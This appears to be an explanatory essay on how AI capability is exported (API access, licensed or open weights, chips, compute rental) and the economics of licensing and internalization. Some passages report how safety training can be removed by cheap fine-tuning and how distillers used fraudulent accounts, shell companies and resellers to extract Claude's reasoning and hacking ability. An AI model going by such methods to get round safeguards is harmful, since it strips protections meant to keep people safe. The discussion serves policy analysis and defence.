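# Why AI capability is exported as API access, weights or hardware, and what that means for control

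## API access, weights and chips: what each hands over

A model developer, cloud company or chipmaker can supply advanced AI capability to a foreign customer in several ways. It can run a model itself and sell access over the internet, send the customer a copy of the trained model, or sell or rent out chips and leave the customer to find a model to run on them. Each of these is an export mode. Governments care about the mode because each one gives the customer something different, and a supplier can take some of those things back much more easily than others.

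### How developers make and run a model

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model on billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most compute-intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the model also requires software, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes that an engineer who has the weights can usually rewrite that software without much trouble. Someone who has the weights therefore needs little else besides computing power to run the model.

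Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as hospital X-rays or text in a language that the original developer neglected. It costs far less than pre-training. It can also undo safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the answers of another, so it doesn't require access to the other model's weights.

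Inference is the use of a finished model, as when a doctor types a question and the model computes a reply. Every reply takes computing power, and the newer reasoning models take more because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. This recurring expense affects what a copy of the weights is worth. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers the theft of weights, assuming that training costs level off while the computing used at deployment grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total at the scale of today's leading models. A lawful buyer of the weights would also have to pay for inference.

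AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs). Operators mount accelerators in servers and house the servers in data centres, which provide power and cooling. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an AI data centre differs from an ordinary one mainly in the number of accelerators and the speed at which they exchange data. A chip's owner can use it to run one developer's model and later switch to a competitor's.

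### One ministry, five modes

A health ministry in a country with no leading AI developer might want a system that summarises patient records, drafts discharge letters and answers clinicians' questions in the national language.

With **API access**, the supplier keeps the weights and runs the computation, and the ministry uses the model over a network. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines an API, or application programming interface, as a set of rules through which AI systems and other software communicate. Hospital software sends requests to the supplier's machines abroad, and only the requests and answers cross the border. The supplier can ordinarily read both, which is the main difficulty when they contain patient records. The ministry pays for what it uses and buys no hardware. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists updates and provider-side controls among the things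 that come with monitored API access, though a ministry may not consider the controls a benefit.

**Licensed weights** are a copy of the model that the supplier gives to a named customer under a contract limiting its use. The contract might allow use only in public hospitals and forbid sharing the file. The ministry runs its copy on chips that it owns or rents, and if it owns them, the requests never leave its network. It pays for the licence, machines, electricity and engineers. If it breaks the terms, the supplier must rely on legal action.

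**Open weights** are model weights that the developer publishes for anyone to download, usually free of charge. The developer may never learn that the ministry uses them. Licence terms vary. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Meta's Llama 3.1, released under Meta's own community licence, with DeepSeek-R1, released under the permissive MIT licence. Both count as open weights because neither developer chooses its users one by one. A health ministry is close to the textbook user of open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists advantages including local use where sensitive data must stay on particular premises or the internet is unreliable, and easier fine-tuning for languages with few speakers online. However, the ministry has to maintain the model itself.

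In a **hardware sale**, the ministry imports servers and owns them outright. The servers come without a model, so the ministry must also license, download or train one. Almost no health ministry can train its own, so a hardware sale is usually paired with a licensed or downloaded model. The chipmaker does not ordinarily see the requests users send to the model. The ministry pays a large sum upfront, then pays for power, cooling and staff.

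Owning the hardware can save a lot of money. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compares the cost of running the same models through cloud APIs and on a server with eight Nvidia chips, and finds the server 2 to 26 times cheaper. One benchmark run with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B cost $92.07 through the cloud and $6.85 on the server. The ministry should expect a smaller saving, because a benchmark keeps the server busy, whereas hospitals use it less at night and an idle server costs nearly as much as a working one.

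**Compute rental** means using someone else's chips remotely and choosing what to run on them. The ministry loads an open or licensed model onto the rented machines, sends its data there and gets results back. The invoice can look much like one for API access, but the ministry picks the model and can replace it. It has less privacy than it would on its own servers, because whoever controls the machine could in principle read its prompts. As Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, ordinary encryption protects data on disk and in transit, but a prompt sits in readable form in memory while the model processes it.

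| Mode | What crosses the border | Who holds the weights | Who owns the chips | Who can see the requests | What the ministry pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Requests and answers | Supplier | Supplier or its cloud company | Supplier, unless the system shuts it out | Use; the supplier bears the hardware cost |
| Licensed weights | A file, under contract | Supplier and ministry | Ministry, or a firm it rents from | Ministry; possibly the chip owner | Licence fee, computing, staff |
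| Open weights | A public file | Anyone who downloads it | Ministry, or a firm it rents from | Ministry; possibly the chip owner | Computing and staff; usually no fee |
| Hardware sale | Chips or servers | Depends on the model the ministry obtains separately | Ministry | Ministry, if it runs the model itself | Purchase price, power, staff, any model licence |
| Compute rental | Data and the chosen model one way, results the other | Ministry, on rented machines | Rental company | Ministry; possibly the rental company | Rent, staff, any model licence |

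The table assumes that the supplier's machines stand abroad. Often they don't.

### Location, ownership and the choice of what runs

Governments that want "digital sovereignty" frequently ask for data centres on their own soil. But a data centre's location doesn't determine who owns it or who decides what runs on it, and the owner may not be the one who decides.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share by value was 56%. "Operated" means running the site or providing cloud services there, which is not the same as owning it. The figures are rough because they rest on public reports up to the third quarter of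 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. Even so, American companies clearly manage a great deal of the computing power outside the United States.

This matters legally because a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, so two states can claim jurisdiction over the same data centre. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, gives the example of Malaysia, which hosts data centres of both Amazon Web Services (AWS) and China's Alibaba. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad.

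Far fewer countries are self-sufficient in AI computing when judged by who owns the data centres than by where they are located. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, an Oxford study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes between the location of computing power, the nationality of the data centres' owners and the nationality of the firms that designed the chips. It surveys nine large cloud providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 33 countries host AI computing from these providers, and 24 of them have hardware suited to training. If the provider must also be domestically owned, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries remain. The survey leaves out smaller local providers, so it probably understates what some countries have.

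A third matter is who chooses what runs on the servers. The ministry could own a building full of rented American servers and select every model on them, or it could have no say over the model, its version or its filters. This control separates compute rental from API access, and it can't be inferred from where the servers are or who owns the building.

### Hard cases

If the supplier serves its API from a data centre in the ministry's capital, patient data stays in the country and local courts have jurisdiction over the building. But the supplier still holds the weights and decides what runs, so the ministry has only API access.

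AWS has put the machines inside the customer's premises. In July 2026, *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) still described closed models such as Claude Opus as reachable only through a vendor's cloud and unable to run on internal hardware. In December, AWS announced that its AI Factories, dedicated installations in customers' data centres, would offer models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), the customer supplies the site, electricity and cooling, and inference runs locally, but management remains tied to a parent AWS region. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, writes that the customer also provides the physical hardware, and names the Turkish bank Akbank as an early user.

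The AWS offer is also API access, regardless of who bought the servers, because the customer cannot take the model file and run it on hardware of its own choosing. AWS deploys and operates the system, and the customer reaches the model through an API. The offer does meet part of the definition of an on-premises model in *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), which is one that runs on the organisation's own servers, so that weights, inputs and outputs all remain within its network. But whether the customer can take the file and run it elsewhere is a better test of whether weights have been transferred.

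The arrangement does not fit one column of the table. AWS promises "zero operator access" to the underlying data, which according to Wheatley means that neither AWS nor Anthropic can access it. The Canadian developer Cohere makes a similar promise for its hosted Model Vault, and Kerner reports that it plans to publish the serving software so that outside auditors can check. These are the vendors' own assurances. If they hold, a supplier can keep its weights and still be unable to see what customers do with them, so keeping the weights does not always give a supplier oversight, the ability to observe and limit use.

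An encrypted model on the customer's own machines is harder to classify. The file crosses the border encrypted and is meant to open only on a chip that can prove it is approved. The company OPAQUE has proposed a standard of this kind, the Weight Custody Manifest, although Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. By the test above, a ministry with such a file stores the weights but doesn't quite hold them. Its contract looks like a licence, but its control over the model is more like that of an API customer for as long as the lock works. If someone breaks the lock, the ministry has licensed weights in the full sense.

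The last case is a model with open weights that most users reach through the developer's paid hosting. Alibaba publishes Qwen3-32B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and also charges for running it on Alibaba Cloud, and Xu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for IBM's Granite models. A hospital that pays Alibaba to run the model has API access, while one that downloads the file is using open weights and pays Alibaba no service fee. The same model can therefore be exported in either mode, depending on the transaction. Unlike a customer of a closed model, the paying hospital can download the same model and run it elsewhere if the service ends.

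### The same modes as trade

Trade economists have long had categories for most of this. The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2013) distinguishes services supplied across a border from services supplied through a commercial presence in the customer's country. Two further categories cover customers and workers who travel. API access from abroad is cross-border supply, like the agreement's own example of tele-medical advice. If the supplier serves the ministry from a local subsidiary instead, the sale counts as commercial presence, and the supplier becomes a foreign investor with property at risk in the country. Compute rental can likewise fall into either category.

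Licensing weights is like licensing a patent or a production process, in that the licensee does the producing and the owner collects a fee. Open weights are harder to track as trade, because a free download is an export at a price of zero and trade statistics, which count payments, will mostly miss it.

A hardware sale is the export of a capital good, a durable product that the buyer uses to produce something else. Onyango reports that, according to the World Trade Organization, trade in "AI-enabling goods" was $4.18 trillion in 2025, up 21.9% in a year. That category includes data transmission equipment, so the total is a poor measure of trade in AI chips alone. The same chips can also be part of both a hardware sale and a compute rental. For example, a Gulf company might import American chips as capital goods and then rent them to the ministry as a service.

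In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for what turned out to be 18 days. The order could work because Anthropic hosted the models. It could not have removed weights already stored on a foreign ministry's hard drives. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts hosted models, which a provider can still monitor, change, limit or revoke after they reach the user, with technology that a company sells and transfers.

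What determines whether a supplier keeps its knowledge in-house and sells only the use of it, licenses it, gives it away, or sells the machines? Once the capability is abroad, what can the supplier still see, limit or take back?

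## Internalization: why a developer keeps the model and sells its use

Economists studied a version of this question long before anyone sold AI models. A company that knows how to make something its foreign competitors can't may sell them that knowledge, or keep it and sell only the product. Economists call the second option internalization, meaning that the company uses the knowledge within its own operations. API access is an unusually pure case because the developer keeps its knowledge in a file on machines it controls, and foreign customers buy only the model's answers.

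### Why firms keep knowledge to themselves

Ronald Coase began this line of thought in "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), where he asked why firms exist when people could buy each task from someone else at the market price. His answer was that using a market has a cost, because people have to find the price, negotiate a contract and check that the other side keeps it. On Coase's account, a firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it outside.

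Knowledge is especially awkward to buy and sell, as Kenneth Arrow explained in a 1962 paper on the economics of invention. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until she has seen it, and once she has seen it she no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's paradox. A chemist with a secret process can describe it vaguely and get a low offer, or describe it exactly and perhaps get no offer. Patents help because the holder can reveal the process and still sue anyone who uses it without paying.

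Peter Buckley and Mark Casson applied the idea to international business in *The Future of the Multinational Enterprise* (1976). Research produces knowledge that factories use, but the market for that knowledge works badly, partly for Arrow's reason and partly because a licensee can pass on what it learns. A firm can avoid that market by owning the factories too. Because several factories can use the same process at once, the firm gains by adding plants in other countries. The theory fits the large number of multinationals in research-heavy industries. It also explains why some firms license instead. A foreign firm may misjudge local customers or come into conflict with the local government, and if these problems are serious enough, licensing a local company is the better choice.

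John Dunning combined these considerations with geography in the late 1970s. In his framework, a firm invests abroad if it has three advantages. An ownership advantage is something valuable that its rivals lack. A location advantage is a reason to produce in the foreign country instead of at home. An internalization advantage is a reason to use its knowledge itself instead of licensing it. The firm produces at home and exports if it lacks the location advantage, and licenses its knowledge if it lacks the internalization advantage.

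API access is internalization wherever the servers are, because the developer keeps the weights. Serving foreign customers from the developer's home country is exporting, while serving them from a data centre in their own country is foreign investment.

Critics accused Dunning of tautology because he was willing to count the ability to internalize as an ownership advantage in its own right. Internalization theory in general risks a similar problem. It holds that firms keep their knowledge when the benefits exceed the costs, but the same could be said of almost any choice a firm makes. The theory is useful only when its users specify the costs in advance and whether each one makes a firm more or less likely to keep its knowledge.

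In "Profiting from Technological Innovation" (1986), David Teece asked why inventors so often lose the profits to someone else. For example, the British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s but lost the market to General Electric and other competitors. Teece's answer depends on how easily others can imitate the invention and who owns the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and a service network. An inventor that is easy to imitate and owns none of these is likely to lose the profits. For AI, the equivalents are chips, data centres and existing relationships with customers. A developer that sells API access has to own or rent them, whereas one that licenses its weights can leave them to the licensee.

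### The argument for API access, premise by premise

The economic case for keeping the model rests on four claims, and each of them is weaker than it first looks.

Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, but most industrial knowledge costs more to transfer. In a 1977 study of 26 international technology transfers, Teece found that the transfer itself accounted for 19% of total project costs on average. Engineers had to travel, train local staff and fix problems, because much of what a chemical company knows is in its employees' heads. A model's ability is stored in a file, so anyone who has the file can copy it without the developer's help.

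A copy of the model is worth less than the original business, though. Whoever takes it still has to pay for inference, and it becomes outdated as better models are released. A developer that releases a better model every few months loses less from a leak than a drugmaker would if someone leaked the formula for a drug it could have sold for another fifteen years.

Contracts prevent copying poorly, especially abroad. A licensor that suspects a breach has to find a copy running on private servers, show that it came from the licensed file and win in a court with jurisdiction over the offender. Even then, the court can't make the weights secret again. The contract also binds only the licensee, so it gives little help against a third party that obtains the file. Copyright may not help either. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that copyright probably protects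 neither the weights nor most of what a model produces.

But many buyers would behave well without a court. A hospital network that wants next year's model has little to gain by passing this year's to others. Economists would call the contract self-enforcing as long as future supply is worth more to the buyer than cheating. This incentive is weakest for buyers that want to build their own models, since they may become competitors. It also does nothing to prevent theft from an honest buyer. Every licence puts the file on another organisation's computers, so the developer's secret is only as safe as the least careful licensee keeps it.

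Buyers underpay for what they can't verify, so a ministry that can't examine a model's weights before paying for a licence will offer less than the weights are worth to it. This is an example of Arrow's information paradox. API access avoids most of the problem, because the ministry can pay for a month and stop if the answers are bad.

The objection is strong here because a developer can let a prospective licensee try the model through an API first. Arrow's chemist couldn't do this, since demonstrating the process more or less revealed it, but a model can answer ten thousand test questions without exposing its weights. A trial should therefore remove much of the buyer's discount. Some uncertainty would remain, because the buyer can't easily check for hidden flaws or a planted backdoor and doesn't know how soon a better model will make the purchase look like a mistake.

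The last claim is that the developer can run the model for foreigners cheaply enough. Distance alone rarely prevents this. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so sending a request 10,000 kilometres and getting the reply back adds roughly a tenth of a second. Somebody waiting for a reasoning model to draft a discharge letter won't notice, but the delay would be a problem for a voice assistant or an agent that makes hundreds of short requests one after another.

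Data-residency rules, which require certain records to stay in the country, can cost much more. The developer must serve the model from local machines, and a small country's customers may never cover the large fixed costs of a data centre. In Dunning's terms, the law has created a location advantage where there was none. Serving foreign customers also takes computing power that can't be used at the same time to serve customers at home or train the next model. When chips are scarce, the true cost of serving foreign customers is therefore what the developer could have earned by using those chips elsewhere. If the developer licenses the model instead, this burden moves to the buyer.

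### A worked example

Suppose API access in a country would bring in revenue of 60 a year for three years, or 180 in total, in arbitrary units. Serving the country over that period costs C, including computing, staff and any local data centre, so the developer's profit is 180 − C.

Alternatively, the developer could license the weights. They are worth 150 to the buyer, which is less than the hosted service is worth, partly because the buyer must pay to run the model. The buyer is unsure of the model's quality, so it offers only 100. There is a 30% chance that the weights leak, which would cost the developer 120 in lost sales. The expected loss is 36, so the licence is worth 64 to the developer.

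API access is more profitable when 180 − C is greater than 64, or when C is below 116. The developer could spend almost two thirds of its revenue on serving the country and still do better by keeping the model.

In general, if the licence sells for P, the chance of a leak is p and a leak costs L, the threshold for C is 180 − P + pL. Stronger legal protection lowers p if it deters copying, and lowers L if the developer can recover damages. It might also raise P, because a developer confident of its legal position can let the buyer examine more before paying.

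| Assumption | Licence is worth | API access beats the licence while C is below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: price 100, leak risk 30%, leak costs 120 | 64 | 116 |
| Better law cuts leak risk to 10% | 88 | 92 |
| No leak risk | 100 | 80 |
| A trial persuades the buyer to pay 150, leak risk 30% | 114 | 66 |
| Buyer pays 150 and leak risk is 10% | 138 | 42 |
| Leak costs 600 because it hurts sales in every country | −80 | 180, above which the developer sells nothing |

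In this example, eliminating leaks lowers the threshold by 36, while persuading the buyer to pay full value lowers it by 50, so the buyer's doubts matter more than the law. The numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the order. Still, the example suggests that a developer interested in licensing should consider trials and warranties as well as legal protection.

The last row is probably closest to a leading developer's position. The price of a licence is limited by what one buyer can pay, but anyone who obtains leaked weights can use them to compete with the developer everywhere. A small country's ministry might be honest and well protected and still be unable to pay enough to offset a modest risk to a global business. If a leak costs the developer 600, selling a licence for 100 loses money on average whenever the chance of a leak exceeds one in six.

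### What patent reforms did to technology transfer

The example implies that firms will send more knowledge abroad when the law protects it better. Branstetter, Fisman and Foley (2006) tested a similar prediction in *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* They used detailed data on American multinationals to see how the flow of technology to the firms' foreign affiliates changed when sixteen countries strengthened their intellectual property laws at various times between 1982 and 1999.

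At the time of the reforms, affiliates paid more in royalties for technology and spent more on research and development, and foreign patent applications rose. Royalties alone could have risen because parent companies charged affiliates more for the same technology, perhaps to save tax, but the extra research and patenting are harder to explain that way. The increases in royalties and research came mainly from affiliates whose parents already relied heavily on patents, as we would expect if patent law caused them.

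However, the affiliates and their parents belonged to the same companies, so the study can't show whether American firms also licensed more to outsiders. The worked example predicts that as leaks become less likely, some developers should switch from keeping the model to licensing it. Royalties within a company don't measure that switch, and they might even have fallen if many firms had made it.

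Patents are also a poor match for weights, because a patent protects a published invention, while developers protect closed weights mostly by keeping them secret. The finding by Branstetter and colleagues has a narrower implication for AI than "better law means more licensing". Even a firm that keeps its knowledge in-house worries about leaks through departing staff and local imitators, and it moves more of that knowledge abroad when the law improves. If countries offered a dependable remedy for stolen weights, developers might first respond by putting more copies in their own foreign data centres.

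### The API leaks too

So far the example has counted losses from leaks only under the licence. But a customer who buys answers through an API can use them to train a competing model. This is called distillation, and it is the most serious objection to the case for API access. It brings back Arrow's paradox in a milder form, because a developer can't sell answers without showing them, and each answer helps the customer copy a little of the model's ability.

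OpenAI has drawn attention to unauthorised distillation since early 2025, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the largest counts. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its reply, to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

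The numbers in the September report were much larger. The daily averages below are each of Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days it covers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
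| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half as high, so the totals alone don't reliably show who was doing the most.

The counts also don't translate directly into training data. They leave out transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which Anthropic found some developers had bought from resellers. They also include exchanges that didn't necessarily produce new training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and Moonshot saved at least a portion of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used much of its access to clean up material it had already collected. A large number of exchanges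 is good evidence of an organised effort, but it doesn't measure how much ability anyone acquired.

The US government went further than Anthropic in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named six firms and described distillation as the "critical core" of their model development. The agencies said the campaigns began in late 2024 or earlier and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek extracted.

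The agencies' dates aren't entirely consistent. They say that DeepSeek extracted data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1's release to early 2025. Yet their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. Perhaps they meant later updates of the DeepSeek models. Either way, the advisory is firmer evidence that the campaigns happened than of how much they contributed to any particular model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

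### How much ability gets across

Anthropic published an experiment in which it trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that a model has to fix. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a model trained on Claude's full written reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

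The full reasoning therefore added 8.6 percentage points on this test, which explains why developers hide it and distillers work so hard to get it. The comparison doesn't show how much the models learned from Claude in total, because that depends on what they would have scored without any Claude data. The summaries would have helped very little if that score were 70%, but a great deal if it were 40%.

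Anthropic says in its September report that distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards didn't carry over. Anthropic has an interest in these conclusions because it competes with the firms it accuses and supports export controls on chips to China, but they are consistent with the effort and money that several companies evidently thought distillation was worth.

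Distilling a model still yields less than stealing its weights. Someone who steals the weights gets everything the model can do at once, whereas a distiller gets an approximation, needs a capable model of its own to train, and has to start again when the original improves. In February Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The developer can also monitor and interrupt distillation, but can't do either with a stolen copy of the weights.

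Teece's framework helps explain who benefits from an approximate copy of a model. Alibaba can sell a slightly inferior model through its large cloud business, but a university laboratory with the same data would have trouble making money from one. Easy imitation hurts the original developer most when the imitator already has chips and customers.

In the worked example, distillation adds an expected loss to the API side, which lowers the threshold for C by the same amount. If that loss is 36, equal to the expected loss from a licence, the two cancel out and API access is the better choice only while C is below 80. A loss of 60 lowers the threshold to 56. Distillation on this scale could lead a developer to license its model in a country that is expensive to serve.

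But a licensee can distil the model too, on its own machines, with no usage limits and with access to reasoning that an API would conceal. A licence goes to only one named buyer, though, while an API is open to thousands of customers the developer has never met. So API access doesn't necessarily leak less. A licence to one trustworthy hospital group could well be safer than an API open to anyone with a credit card. The safest option would be an API that serves only customers the developer has checked.

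### Defences and their price

Developers have responded by reducing how much distillers can extract through the API. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new measures cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure measures the reduction in how much of Claude's reasoning distillers extract.

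This large fall is in the reasoning text that Anthropic could observe, and it doesn't imply an equal fall in the ability that distillers acquire. Every customer can still get ordinary answers and summaries, since they are the product. The figures also exclude distillers that escape detection.

The defences also cost money. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic (tokens are the fragments of text used to measure usage) and described the lost revenue as meaningful. Some honest developers had to rewrite software that relied on Claude. The filter that blocks extraction attempts wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and since late September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake.

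Distillation complicates the theory because a distiller is a paying customer, often a very large one. A licensee that leaks weights cheats the developer after a single payment, whereas a distiller pays for every exchange unless it uses stolen credentials. The harm comes months later, when a rival model appears, and falls partly on other developers. Anthropic acknowledged that doing nothing is often easier. A developer that cares mainly about this year's revenue might reasonably tolerate some distillation.

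One developer's defences can also push distillers towards another developer's models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract hacking ability from Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they judged to be less well protected. The safeguards protected Fable, but they did less for American developers as a group and did not protect all of Anthropic's own models.

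### Refusing customers by country and owner

Some developers refuse to sell to whole classes of customers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It gives national security as the reason, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes it as citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks", so leakage is only one of the motives. But the rule makes economic sense as a response to leakage, even though it turns away many businesses that have no interest in building AI models.

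Suppose serving a customer earns 180 and costs 100, for a profit of 80. If successful distillation would cost the developer 600 across all its markets, it should refuse any customer with more than about a 13% chance of distilling the model successfully. It usually can't estimate that chance for each customer. Nationality and ownership are crude substitutes, but they're easy to apply, and a developer with a lot to lose in other markets may reject many harmless customers to keep out a few dangerous ones.

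A rule based on location alone would be easy to avoid, since a Chinese company could buy through its office in Singapore. Most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic connected to one Moonshot operation appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Adding ownership to the rule covers a subsidiary that declares its parent company, but it doesn't stop a front company. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious connection to itself, which resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and gave MiniMax a way to collect the conversations.

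The restrictions have also created a market for getting around them. Many people in China want to use Claude for ordinary work but can't buy it from Anthropic, so they go to resellers, some of which record the conversations and sell them to AI developers. A programmer in Shanghai who only wants help with her code can therefore end up supplying training data to one of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic would have a better view of her use if its own rules let it sell to her directly. The company now requires some suspicious accounts, including those that seem to operate from China, Russia or Iran, to verify their users' identity, and bans those that don't.

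## Licensing weights for a fee

A licensee can hurt the developer without leaking the weights or breaking its contract, by winning customers who would otherwise have paid the developer. The earlier worked example counted only the harm from a leak. *The Licensing Dilemma* (Fosfuri, 2006) gives the example of RCA, the American electronics company, which licensed its colour television technology to several Japanese firms for use only in Japan. The firms mastered it quickly and were soon competing with RCA in the United States.

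Even so, large companies in some industries regularly license their technology to firms that may compete with them. Whether AI developers should do the same depends partly on how many other developers have a similar model to sell.

### Why license a competitor?

Arora and Fosfuri (2003), in *Licensing the market for technology*, explain the choice of whether to license by comparing two effects on the licensor's profit. The revenue effect is what the licensee pays, less the cost of arranging the deal. Rent dissipation is the profit the licensor loses because it has a new competitor. They study markets where several firms own technologies that do the same job, whereas earlier economists had mostly studied an inventor with no competing technology.

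Suppose buyers pay a price P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity all firms sell, and each unit costs 20 to supply. Each firm chooses its quantity taking the others' as given, which economists call Cournot competition. With N identical firms, each sells 80/(N + 1) units and earns a profit of 6,400/(N + 1)².

A sole supplier sells 40 units at a price of 60 and makes a profit of 1,600. If it licenses one rival, the price falls to about 47 and each firm makes 711. Even if the supplier takes all of the rival's profit as its fee, it makes only 1,422, so it refuses to license.

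If there are already two suppliers, each earning 711, and one of them licenses a third firm, the price falls to 40 and each of the three earns 400. The licensor keeps its own 400 and collects the licensee's 400, for a total of 800, which is 89 more than before. The other supplier's profit drops from 711 to 400. Together the two original suppliers earn 1,200 instead of 1,422, so the licence is profitable only because the other supplier bears much of the loss.

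The other supplier has the same incentive. If it responds by selling a licence too, it earns 512 instead of 400. Both suppliers then earn 512, but each would have earned 711 if neither had licensed. In this simple version, the race never ends because each supplier always wants to sell one more licence than the other. In practice, the cost of negotiating each deal and transferring the technology would stop it.

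| Suppliers at the start | Each earns | A supplier that sells one licence earns | Gain from licensing | Share of the licensee's profit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,422 | −178 | 125%, so never |
| 2 | 711 | 800 | 89 | 78% |
| 3 | 400 | 512 | 112 | 56% |
| 4 | 256 | 356 | 100 | 44% |
| 5 | 178 | 261 | 83 | 36% |

The prediction is that AI developers will license more when more of them have models of similar quality. With more suppliers, the licensor bears a smaller part of the damage (last column), so it can accept a lower fee. But the gain peaks at three suppliers, because stronger competition also reduces what a licensee can afford to pay. If each deal cost 90 to arrange, only firms in markets with three or four suppliers would license.

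### What the prediction depends on

The most important assumption is that the models are close substitutes. A licensee sells the same product as its licensor, so if customers see large differences between suppliers, the licensee mainly takes the licensor's own customers. In the working-paper version, Arora and Fosfuri (1999) show that firms sell fewer licences the more their products differ. They get a similar result when firms compete on price, so it doesn't depend on the Cournot assumption. A developer whose coding model is clearly the best is close to being a sole supplier for programmers who need it, even if a dozen other companies sell good chatbots.

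The licensor also has to capture most of the licensee's profit, at least when there are few suppliers. A buyer that can get competing offers from several developers may not pay that much, and a good free model would push the fee down further. But such a buyer can enter the market even if one developer refuses to license to it, so the developer that refuses faces the extra competition anyway and misses the fee.

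Arora and Fosfuri also find that a research laboratory with no production licenses more than a large producer because it has no sales to lose. Its presence can push producers to license more too. The AI equivalent would be a developer with a good model but few customers and little computing power.

The example assumes that the licensee sells to the same customers as the licensor, but a hospital that runs a model only for its own staff doesn't enter the market. The developer loses any API fees the hospital used to pay, but the price for everyone else stays the same. If rent dissipation were the only concern, customers that use the model only internally would be the best licensees. Yet they rarely get frontier weights (those of the most capable models), so something else must matter too.

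### The chemical industry

Chemical companies have licensed their production processes widely since the 1950s, and several companies often own different processes for making the same product. That makes the industry a good place to test the theory. Fosfuri studied 153 large firms and 107 products. He used plants from 1980 to 1985 to identify which firms had the technology for each product, then counted the plants in each region of the world for which those firms sold licences between 1986 and 1996.

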